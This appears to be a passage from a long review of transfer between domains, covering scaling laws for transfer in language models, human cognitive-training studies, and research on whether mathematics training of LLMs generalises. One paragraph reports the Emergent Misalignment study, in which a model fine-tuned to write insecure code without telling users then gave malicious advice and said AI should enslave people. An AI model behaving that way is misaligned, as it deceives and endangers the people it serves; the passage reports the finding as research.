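Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in amounts of data. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and others on ordinary text followed by Python. They then worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size, starting from scratch, would have needed in order to predict Python as well as the model that had learned from text first. They call this amount the effective data transferred, *D*<sub>T</sub>. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

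*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* × (*D*<sub>F</sub>)<sup>α</sup> × *N*<sup>β</sup>

*D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning. *N* is the number of model parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The researchers fitted the constants *k*, α and β to their experimental results. For transfer from text to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

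For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, (300,000)<sup>0.18</sup> is about 9.7 and (40,000,000)<sup>0.38</sup> is about 774, so *D*<sub>T</sub> is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. The text pre-training was equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. The paper gives a multiple of about 1,000 for the same case, taken from a graph of the measured results, so the formula should be trusted only to within a factor of two or so.

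With ten times as much Python, *D*<sub>T</sub> would rise by only half, and the multiple would fall from 475 to about 72. Pre-training therefore helps most when target data are scarce. A model ten times larger would gain about 2.4 times as much from the same text.

Hernandez and colleagues also pre-trained models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. That changed *k* to 210,000 and α to 0.096, which makes *D*<sub>T</sub> about 545 million characters in the same example, nearly four times as much as with text alone. One would expect an increase if Java and C are closer to Python than English is. The researchers interpret α as a measure of closeness, with lower values for closer sources. But they were surprised at how little the other languages helped, and concluded that training on the target itself is better if possible.

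The measure departs from the definition of transfer given above because the comparison model starts from scratch. *D*<sub>T</sub> therefore includes any benefit that long training on almost any text would have provided. Comparing the two pre-training mixes is closer to a matched control, since both models had broad training and only its content differed.

The formula also stops working when Python data is plentiful. Small models pre-trained on text did worse than models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a small model needs to approach its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification because they think pre-training can leave parameters unable to adapt well. They had done little to tune the fine-tuning procedure and thought better tuning might remove the effect.

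### What later studies changed

Hernandez and colleagues studied only one target and did not vary the amount of pre-training. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did both, fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five targets from 15 different points in its pre-training. He fitted a formula for the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions:

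*L* = (*A* × *p*<sup>−α</sup> + *G*) × *f*<sup>−β</sup> + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pre-training, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove. *A*, α and β are fitted constants, but their values and meanings differ from those in the 2021 formula. As pre-training grows, *A* × *p*<sup>−α</sup> shrinks towards zero but *G* remains. Barnett calls *G* the transfer gap, and it limits how much pre-training on a given source can help with a given target.

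The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented universe. With unlimited pre-training and *f* at 1,000, the formula predicts a loss about 0.11 above its floor for the mathematics papers and about 1.1 above for the encyclopedia. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, though it is not language. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for the model to learn. A small gap can therefore mean either that pre-training taught the model what it needed for the target data or that there was little to learn from that data.

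*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of effective data to many sources at once. It defines a model's effective data in one language as its data in that language plus a weighted amount of its data in every other language, adjusted for repeated text. If Spanish had a weight of 0.1 for Portuguese, ten words of Spanish would count as one word of Portuguese.

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained a model on a 50:50 mix of two languages until it predicted the target language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target alone. If this takes 84 billion tokens, half of them are in the target language, so the other language contributed nothing and the score is zero. If it takes 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63) / 42, or 0.5. If it takes more than 84 billion, the score is negative. They measured 80 pairs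 directly and estimated the rest of a table of 1,444. Pairs that share a writing system averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Negative transfer can partly reflect limited model capacity, and they found that adding languages harmed larger models less.

More pre-training can also make a model worse at the target. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, though it had been the better model before fine-tuning. Longer pre-training had made the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. The researchers did not see this drop in 7-billion-parameter models, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. In Barnett's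 formula, more pre-training always lowers the loss, so the formula cannot represent this effect.

*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) offers a more practical test. The researchers divided a fixed training budget among several kinds of medical scan in two ways. Both used the same calibration, but one accounted for how much training on each kind of scan helped with the others, while the other assumed it didn't help at all. At one budget, the division that accounted for transfer gave a 51% lower loss. This is good evidence of transfer, because accounting for it would not have improved the division if training on one kind of scan had taught the model nothing about the others.

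Theory lags behind these experiments. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, note that earlier theoretical work had not established when using a source and a target together improves the rate of learning over using either alone. A better rate gives an advantage that grows with the amount of data, while the benefit of a fixed head start shrinks.

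### Results that look like transfer

A model's score in a target domain can rise after training in a source domain even if the skill in question did not carry over. Each of the usual other explanations for the rise needs its own control.

Apparent transfer may occur because target material was already in the training data. The mathematics problems in the earlier example might include logic puzzles copied from a law school entrance test. Researchers can search for such copies and remove them, or write a test after the training data were collected. Barnett used mathematics papers published after his model's training data were collected, and a fictional encyclopedia that no earlier writer could have produced. If removing material is impractical, researchers can add a known amount and measure the effect. Hernandez and colleagues worried that their ordinary text contained scraps of Python. Before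 any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If hidden Python were the whole explanation, mixing in another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount. It rose 4.5-fold, so the researchers concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from text.

Practice with the answer format can also raise a score. Suppose the mathematics and legal tests both require a single letter from A to E, while the control copy is trained to write paragraphs about history. The mathematics copy may gain on law only because it has stopped adding explanations that the scoring program cannot read. A fair control would train on history questions with the same five options and instructions. If that copy also reached 46%, the mathematics would have contributed nothing. Researchers can also give both copies the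 legal problems in an unfamiliar format, such as a written answer that a lawyer marks.

Source training may also draw out an ability that the model already had. GPT-6 Astra's results with different software show that a low score can badly understate what a model can do. To test for this, researchers should give the original model clear instructions, a few worked legal examples and many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 2% to 50% has made an existing ability more reliable. The tests should require answers that are hard to guess, since 100 guesses at a five-option question will nearly always include the right one. Psychologists see the same problem in people, who often fail to apply a solution they have just read until someone hints that it is relevant.

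Whether this counts as transfer depends partly on the definition. The mathematics training caused the better legal score, so the result meets the causal definition. But the training did not give the model new legal ability, and a simpler method, such as better instructions, might have raised the score as much. Researchers who claim transfer should specify whether they mean that training in one domain improved the score in another or that it gave the model new ability there.

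Two skills may also rise together because stronger models had more data and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that as models improved on text like their training data, they improved on other kinds of text by about the same amount, with a roughly constant gap between the two. For example, a small model might score 30% in mathematics and 35% in law, and a large one 60% and 65%. Both scores rise by 30 points, but learning one subject need not have helped with the other, just as Fable 5.2 could have learned circuits and proofs separately. To check, researchers can train two large models of the same size with the same computing power, replacing the mathematics in one model's training data with something else. If that model still scores 65% in law, the mathematics was not responsible.

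### Whether "between domains" still means anything

The training data of a model pre-trained on nearly all public text includes statutes, proofs, court judgments and essays on the mathematics of evidence. One could argue that it makes no sense to ask whether such a model transfers skill from mathematics to law, because neither subject is new to it and many documents contain both. The boundary between the subjects is also somewhat arbitrary, and although it helps universities organize courses, it may have no counterpart in a model's parameters.

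Stein's paradox, a statistical result, makes the benefits of broad training harder to interpret. When someone estimates three or more quantities from noisy data, a method that pools all the data can have a lower expected total error than separate estimates, even if the quantities are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that the gains from training language models on varied data may be an example. If so, a broadly trained model could do better overall without applying knowledge of one subject to another.

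The opposing argument is that transfer concerns a difference in training, which researchers can still create. They can take a model trained on all public text, train one copy on extra mathematics and another on extra history, and compare their scores on legal tests. This works even if domains are not natural kinds, as long as the researchers say which material they added and what they tested. Measurements also show that differences between kinds of text still matter after broad pre-training. Barnett's gaps varied fifteenfold among targets for the same pre-trained model. Longpre and colleagues' predictions explained 82% of the variation in results for new language mixtures when they gave particular languages their own weights, compared with 66% when they lumped all the other languages together.

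The sceptical argument is right that a finished model's breadth alone does not show how much its ability in one subject depends on its training in another. The experimental argument is better for deciding what to train next, which is the decision builders of specialised systems face. It does not settle what would have happened if pre-training had contained no mathematics. That question also has a definite answer, but finding it requires pre-training a second model, which few people outside the largest companies can afford.

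### A checklist for claims of transfer

- What exactly were the source and the target, and on which dimensions do they differ?
- Did the control start from the same model and receive as much training, in the same format, without the source material?
- Could the target problems, or close copies, have been in either model's training data?
- How well does the original model do with clear instructions, worked examples and many attempts?
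- Is the claimed benefit immediate success, faster learning or a higher final level?
- Is the gap larger than the variation between repeated runs?
- Did the researchers report every target they tested, including any that got worse?
- Would the same effort have achieved more if it had gone into training on the target?

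## Whether human skills transfer between domains

Teachers have long hoped that some school exercises strengthen general powers such as attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea with simple tasks. Four people practised judging the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres. Before and after the practice, they also judged the areas of larger rectangles and other shapes, such as triangles, circles, and trapezoids. They improved less on these than on the practised rectangles, and the gain generally shrank as the sizes or shapes became less similar to the practised ones.

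Results also varied between people who did the same exercises. In a smaller experiment, subject T.'s error fell to 39% of its starting level on rectangles and 43% on triangles. Subject W.'s error fell to 38% on rectangles but more than doubled on triangles. Thorndike and Woodworth reasoned that if practice had strengthened a general power of judgement, everyone should have gained fairly evenly. A third subject, N., began with only a vague idea of a square centimetre. Looking at four sample areas for two minutes cut her error on some test shapes to 38% of its starting level.

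In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy on other letter pairs rose most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Eight other people who took three of the tests twice without practising in between became slightly faster but missed more words.

Thorndike and Woodworth argued that practice carries over only where two tasks share elements, such as a letter to look for, a habit of eye movement or a unit of measurement. If this theory of identical elements is right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. The experiments were rough, with few subjects and tests of unequal difficulty, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking individual records too seriously. The experiments are better evidence that gains shrink quickly as a task changes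 than that they disappear.

### Chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises

Later researchers hoped to overcome this limit by training abilities that many tasks use. Chess, for example, requires working memory, the ability to briefly hold and manipulate information. If chess lessons improved children's working memory in general, their mathematics might improve too.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled trials in which children learned chess or music or did working-memory exercises. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 is three points on an intelligence test with the usual standard deviation of 15 points.

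| Training and outcome | All trials | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: cognitive and school tests | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music: cognitive and school tests | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory exercises: cognitive and school tests | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Memory exercises: other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Passive controls carry on as usual, while active controls take up another engaging activity. Children who start something new may do better on the final test because they are excited or expect to improve, and active controls get the same boost. When music training is compared with active controls, its effect almost disappears (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.12). But the effect of memory exercises on other memory tasks hardly changes, so comparison with active controls does not remove every benefit.

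*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled meta-analyses covering 1,555 effects from 21,968 people. Its first model covers near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks, in 99 samples. The second covers far transfer from the same training to outcomes such as reasoning and language, in 119 samples. The third adds far transfer from music, chess, video games and games that involve physical exercise, for a total of 233 samples.

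| Average effect | Uncorrected | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, memory training | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer, all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Publication bias arises because journals prefer positive results, so small trials with disappointing results may never be published. The usual correction fits a line relating each trial's effect to its standard error, then uses the line to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise trial would have.

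The final estimate of zero is less exact than it looks because, when the correction found no clear positive effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero. For action video games with active controls, the correction gave −0.43, which they judged far too negative, so they used −0.01 from another method. These choices do not affect the far-transfer results with active controls alone. Pooling all 134 of those samples directly gave an effect of 0.03, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The top of that range is only about one point on an intelligence test.

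The differences between programmes were also no larger than chance would produce. Individual trials often conflict because they are small. The median group had about 20 people, but a trial needs around 175 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

### Why chess players score above average

Sala and Gobet report that chess players outscore non-players on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation, and that stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. Selection can produce this pattern without any transfer. Suppose half the 1,000 pupils in a school score 110 on an intelligence test and the other half score 90. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second join the chess club, the club has 200 members who score 110 and 50 who score 90, for an average of 106. The other pupils average 98. Members lead by eight points, slightly more than half a standard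 deviation, even though chess has changed nobody's score. If the weaker members give up sooner, the average among those who become masters will be even higher.

A trial that assigns pupils to chess at random removes this difference. Research on expertise suggests why chess lessons do so little for other skills. Masters recognise tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge is of little use outside chess.

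### Evidence for wider effects

The best-known claims of far transfer concern n-back training. In a 2-back exercise, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of this training and found a gain of 0.24 in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. According to Sala and colleagues, a 2016 reanalysis found that the gain disappears in studies with active controls.

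Au and colleagues argued in 2020 that the choice of control group makes no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that their analysis pooled reviews with overlapping trials and mixed near transfer with far. Mixing the two matters because the choice of control seems unimportant for near transfer. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) found a gain of 0.18 on untrained memory tasks, with similar results for active and passive controls.

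Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in favour of n-back in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*. They separated training that makes people keep updating what they remember, as n-back does, from training in recalling lists. Updating training improved outcomes other than memory by 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.19, while recall training improved them by only 0.01. Updating training also improved recall more than recall training improved updating. They argue that similarity alone cannot explain this, since the two tasks are equally similar in both directions. But the difference between the two kinds of training on non-memory outcomes fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). Fu and colleagues also didn't require the studies' control groups to be active, and 0.12 is the same effect that Sala and colleagues found before their corrections.

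Other recent work is less encouraging. *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults* (2024) reports that young adults improved at an n-back exercise over 12 sessions but showed neither near nor far transfer. In *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024) pooled meta-analyses of memory exercises, physical activity, mindfulness and video games. They found that working memory improved by 0.335, but suggest that the benefit in daily life may be minimal.

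The claim that music training transfers to other skills is easier to defend. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, re-examined a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found that some active controls had practised the skill being tested. For example, some trained in the sounds of language and were then tested on them. Music training could have helped and still shown no advantage over such controls. When Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, the average effect was 0.21 and the type of control group no longer made a significant difference. This weakens the case that music has no effect, though the average still includes many trials with passive controls.

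### What schooling does

Schooling lasts far longer than any of these programmes. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises intelligence scores by roughly one to five points, as *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (2024) reports their estimates as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education, and questions whether the last gain is real. Studies of higher education adjust for an earlier intelligence score, but the earlier test is imprecise, so the adjustment can leave in some of the original advantage of people who stay in education.

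Studies of basic education have stronger designs. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Researchers compared the intelligence test scores of more than 100,000 men at age 19 and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, describe this reform and ask whether such gains are in general ability or in particular skills. They used data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten tests at about 70. A model in which education raised particular skills fitted the data better than models in which it raised general ability. In the best model, education had no direct effect on three of the ten tests, all of which measured short-term memory.

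The evidence on whether human skills transfer between domains is divided. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling improved working memory and fluid intelligence, as well as acquired knowledge, in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. But higher scores may come partly from learning at school how to take tests and what the tester wants. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (2025) reports that British children gave the expected kind of response on standard tests of mental control much more often than children from communities with little or no schooling.

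The evidence on schooling is compatible with the failure of short courses. Half the memory-training studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed lasted seven hours or less. If a school year contains 900 hours of lessons, seven hours' share of the Norwegian gain would be about 0.03 points, which no trial could detect. Schools also teach reading, arithmetic and much else, so their lessons share many more elements with an intelligence test than chess does.

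### Making shared structure explicit

Teaching can also help people notice what two problems have in common. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy healthy tissue if used at full strength. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Roughly 30% of these students solved the tumour problem without a hint, and about 75% solved it when the experimenters told them the story might help. Gick and Holyoak later found that comparing two such stories made students more likely to solve the problem without a hint.

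This is transfer from warfare to medicine, but it fits the theory of identical elements if an abstract plan counts as an element. It is also a much smaller achievement than the one promised for brain training. The students applied one solution soon after reading it, and nothing suggests they became better at reasoning in general.

### From people to AI models

People who practise a skill usually improve at it and at closely related skills, but short courses do little for distantly related ones. Years of schooling have wider effects, though it is unclear how much of the gain is in general ability. Sala and Gobet conclude that the most effective way to acquire a skill is to train that skill, which is similar to the argument for building specialised AI.

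There are reasons to expect AI models to behave similarly. The theory of identical elements isn't specific to brains. The models that Hernandez and colleagues trained also learned more about Python from other programming languages than from English. Fu and colleagues cite computer simulations in which models trained on fine visual distinctions generalised better to coarse ones than models trained on coarse distinctions did to fine ones. Some human training also transfers better in one direction. Selection has a counterpart in AI too, since a model may score highly in two subjects because of its greater size and computing power.

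However, training a person differs greatly from training a model. Sala and colleagues caution that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the people and programmes they examined. Those people already had developed minds when they began a few hours of exercises, whereas a model usually starts pre-training with random parameters and gets nearly all its abilities from training. Models also train on far more material. Springer and colleagues pre-trained a small model on 3 trillion tokens, or very roughly 2.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 50,000 years to read them.

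Each person has to spend years on a general education that they could have spent practising a trade, whereas an AI developer pays for broad training only once.

Fine-tuning a trained model on one subject is the closest AI parallel to a course of chess or memory exercises, so the human results are a reason to doubt that fine-tuning will improve distant skills much. They are much weaker evidence about pre-training, which is more like a whole childhood of learning than a seven-hour course.

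## Whether language models carry skills from one domain to another

Many researchers study transfer in language models by training a model on mathematics and then testing it on coding, science, law or conversation. They mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on twelve benchmarks. Four were in mathematics. Four covered other reasoning: coding, graduate-level science, planning and health-care examinations. The last four, which they call non-reasoning tasks, involved answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting invented facts and common sense about time. Their Transferability Index compares the gain in one of the other groups with the gain in mathematics:

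TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The relative gain on a benchmark is the new score minus the starting score, divided by the starting score. If a model rises from 40% to 60% in mathematics, its relative gain is 50%. If it also rises from 50% to 55% in coding, its relative gain there is 10% and the index is 20. A negative index means that the model got worse at the other tasks as it got better at mathematics.

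Nine of the models in the list of indices learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions. All nine had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3 to −166. Five of the six models that learned by reinforcement learning (RL) had a positive index for these tasks.

The comparison is uneven because Huan and colleagues measured all six RL models against raw pre-trained models, but measured seven of the nine imitators against models that had already learned to follow instructions, which left more room for their scores to fall. On the instruction-following test, for example, the imitator OpenThinker2-7B scores 47.7% and the RL model SimpleRL-7B scores 48.4%, but the first score counts as a fall from 80.0% and the second as a rise from 47.4%. Baselines don't explain all of the difference between the two groups, though, since OpenThinker2 scored only 0.1% at spotting invented facts,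 compared with 28.9% for SimpleRL.

Huan and colleagues removed this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a raw model with 14 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, which wrote out long deliberations for one copy and shorter solutions for the other. The table gives the average score in each group of benchmarks.

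| Copy | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation of short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL raised all three averages. (The paper gives an RL average of 60.0 on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) Imitating long solutions raised the mathematics average almost as much but more than halved the average on non-reasoning tasks.

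The gains in other reasoning depend heavily on one planning test, ACPBench. The starting model got 10.7% of its multiple-choice questions right, perhaps because it often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. All three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%, a relative gain of more than 500%, which dominates the index for other reasoning. Recalculated from the listed scores, that index is about 84 for RL and 86 for imitation of long solutions, so the two methods are practically tied. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for RL and slightly below zero for imitation of long solutions. Much of that difference comes from coding, where RL raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6% and imitation of long solutions lowered it to 21.9%.

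The scores themselves are a better guide than the index, which can also mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics. A small gain magnifies losses on other tasks. The copy that imitated short solutions lost fewer points on non-reasoning tasks than the copy that imitated long ones, but its index was lower (−250 compared with −41) because it had gained so little in mathematics.

### Why imitation did more damage

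RL on the tablet problem reinforces sentences the model already writes, such as "300 divided by 75 is 4", so the model's parameters need to change only slightly. A stronger model might begin its solution with "Hmm, let me think about what the question is asking." A copy of the first model trained to imitate this solution has to learn the stronger model's writing style as well as its arithmetic.

On-policy training uses text that the model itself has just produced. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies it as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning, such as fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions. This revision matters because the 2025 experiment had left other explanations open, including that its supervised runs used a learning rate, which scales each parameter update, 50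 times as high as the RL run's.

The researchers measured how far each copy's predictions had moved from the starting model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is one model's probability for a token and *q* is the other's, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. On instruction-following tasks, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions. As a rough illustration, if the starting model gave "Dear" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of a letter, a divergence of 0.019 would mean a fall to about 0.84, and 0.283 a fall to about 0.62.

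When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote an ordinary one. A copy trained by imitation discussed at length how to begin, repeated itself for 3,120 tokens, and was still discussing the instructions when its reply ended.

Huan and colleagues also attribute the damage to drift in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They reduced these numbers to two dimensions and measured how far their average moved during training. On mathematics problems, it moved 8.5 units after RL and 19.2 after imitation of long solutions. But drift measured this way explains little of the damage, because on non-reasoning tasks the distances were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, although the copy trained with RL scored 53.2% and the copy trained by imitation 21.1%.

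The imitators may not have lost much knowledge either. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B can reason before it answers or answer directly, using the same parameters. It averages about 70% on the non-reasoning tasks when it answers directly and 29% when it reasons first. At spotting invented facts, it scores 70.7% when it answers directly and 5.5% when it reasons first. Switching modes doesn't remove knowledge from the parameters, so some of the low scores probably reflect a way of answering that suits these tests badly. A user who wants an email is still worse off, but developers may find this easier to correct than lost knowledge.

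Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly in unrelated domains. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave people. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Copies trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did copies trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Because these controls were so similar to the main experiment, the result is strong evidence of far transfer, though of a disposition rather than a skill. Developers who fine-tune a model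 for one narrow job therefore need to test its behaviour well outside that job.

### Where the gains stop

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open-weight RL models with the models each was trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model was trained on and fell 3.19 points in other domains.

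Outside their training domains, the models' results ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, with a median loss of about 2.5. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, so they had no gain to carry over. Some of the biggest losses also look like problems with answer format. One model fell from 64% to 7% on questions about whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would get about half of these right, so the model had probably stopped answering in a readable form.

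Hu and colleagues also trained models themselves, which gives better evidence. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason, and used RL to train separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding or knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own domain. In a longer run on mathematics, the gap between mathematics and other domains widened. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47.

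Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, both statistically significant. They count this as further evidence of weak generalisation because the gap between the two gains was again about five points. But the gap only shows that the training helped more with mathematics. The gain elsewhere would be expected if some of the benefit transferred, though the results there were very uneven. The model's score on a medical examination rose from 20% to 54%, while its score on basic programming problems fell from 56% to 40%.

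The researchers argue that gains in one domain carry over to another when the two use similar reasoning steps. Among the existing models, those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in coding, but lost 0.27 in knowledge-intensive subjects. The researchers had one language model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and coding, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive subjects, and 0.69 between coding and those subjects.

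This idea is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, where the elements are kinds of reasoning steps. Three comparisons are too few to establish it, and the labels for the steps are broad. "Checking" could mean substituting a number into an equation or rereading a statute, and practice at one may not improve the other.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues started with a raw model. RL on mathematics can teach such a model to work step by step and give a clear final answer, which helps on almost any test. Hu and colleagues generally chose models that could already do this, so they had fewer generally useful skills left to learn from further RL. Their Llama result fits this explanation, because the Llama model could follow instructions but lacked the DeepSeek model's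 training in long reasoning.

The choice of tests also affects the results. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics raised the science score by 15.1 points and the coding score by 10.9, but the health-care examination score by only 2.6. Hu and colleagues gave much more weight to subjects like health care. The two papers therefore agree more on individual subjects than their conclusions suggest. Training on mathematics often helps with coding but does little for questions that depend on medical or legal knowledge.

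The experiments also differed in model size, with one using a model of 14 billion parameters and the other mainly using one of 1.5 billion. Nobody has changed the features that differ between the experiments one at a time. Neither study included a control copy trained with RL for equally long on unrelated material, so what looks like an effect of mathematics in either study may be a general effect of RL.

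### Drawing out what pre-training taught

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a short program would do without running it). They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers. They used RL to train copies of two raw Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on either 3,000 problems from a single domain or 18,000 from all six.

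Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only when the model trained on them directly. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to pre-training, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three domains. In their account, RL in one domain could draw out ability that the models already had in mathematics, code or science, but the models had to learn new skills for logic, simulation and tables.

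Giving the starting models many attempts at each problem helps test this explanation. The models trained on GURU solved logic puzzles about who lives in which house that the starting models did not solve. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers worked, reports that the smaller model stopped improving after 32 attempts, while the larger one was still improving at 256. This supports the claim that RL taught something new about logic. The role of pre-training is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the pattern of results. Cheng says in the article that they "assume" mathematics benefits from heavy pre-training.

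The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Models trained only on hard mathematics scored higher on hard mathematics but got worse at easier tasks in other domains. A laboratory that tested them only on competition problems would see the improvement and miss the losses. MBZUAI concludes that what RL teaches or draws out depends on the difficulty and structure of the training problems. If so, "mathematics" is too broad a description of the source domain.

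Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, studied nearly the same six domains in smaller, mostly newer models and found a different pattern. RL on 1,000 table problems raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while RL on 1,000 mathematics problems raised them by 5.0. Simulation therefore improved a good deal without any simulation training, contrary to the GURU result. Mathematics was among the least useful domains to train on.

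They also used transfer to decide what a model should train on next. Their method favours domains that adjust the model's parameters in a similar direction to the other domains. Average accuracy was up to 2.8 points higher than with a method that considered only how much the model was currently learning from each domain. This is practical evidence that learning transferred between domains in their models. But the disagreement with GURU suggests that which domains help which others depends on the model and its training history, so a developer cannot rely on existing results for a new model.

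### From puzzles to mathematics

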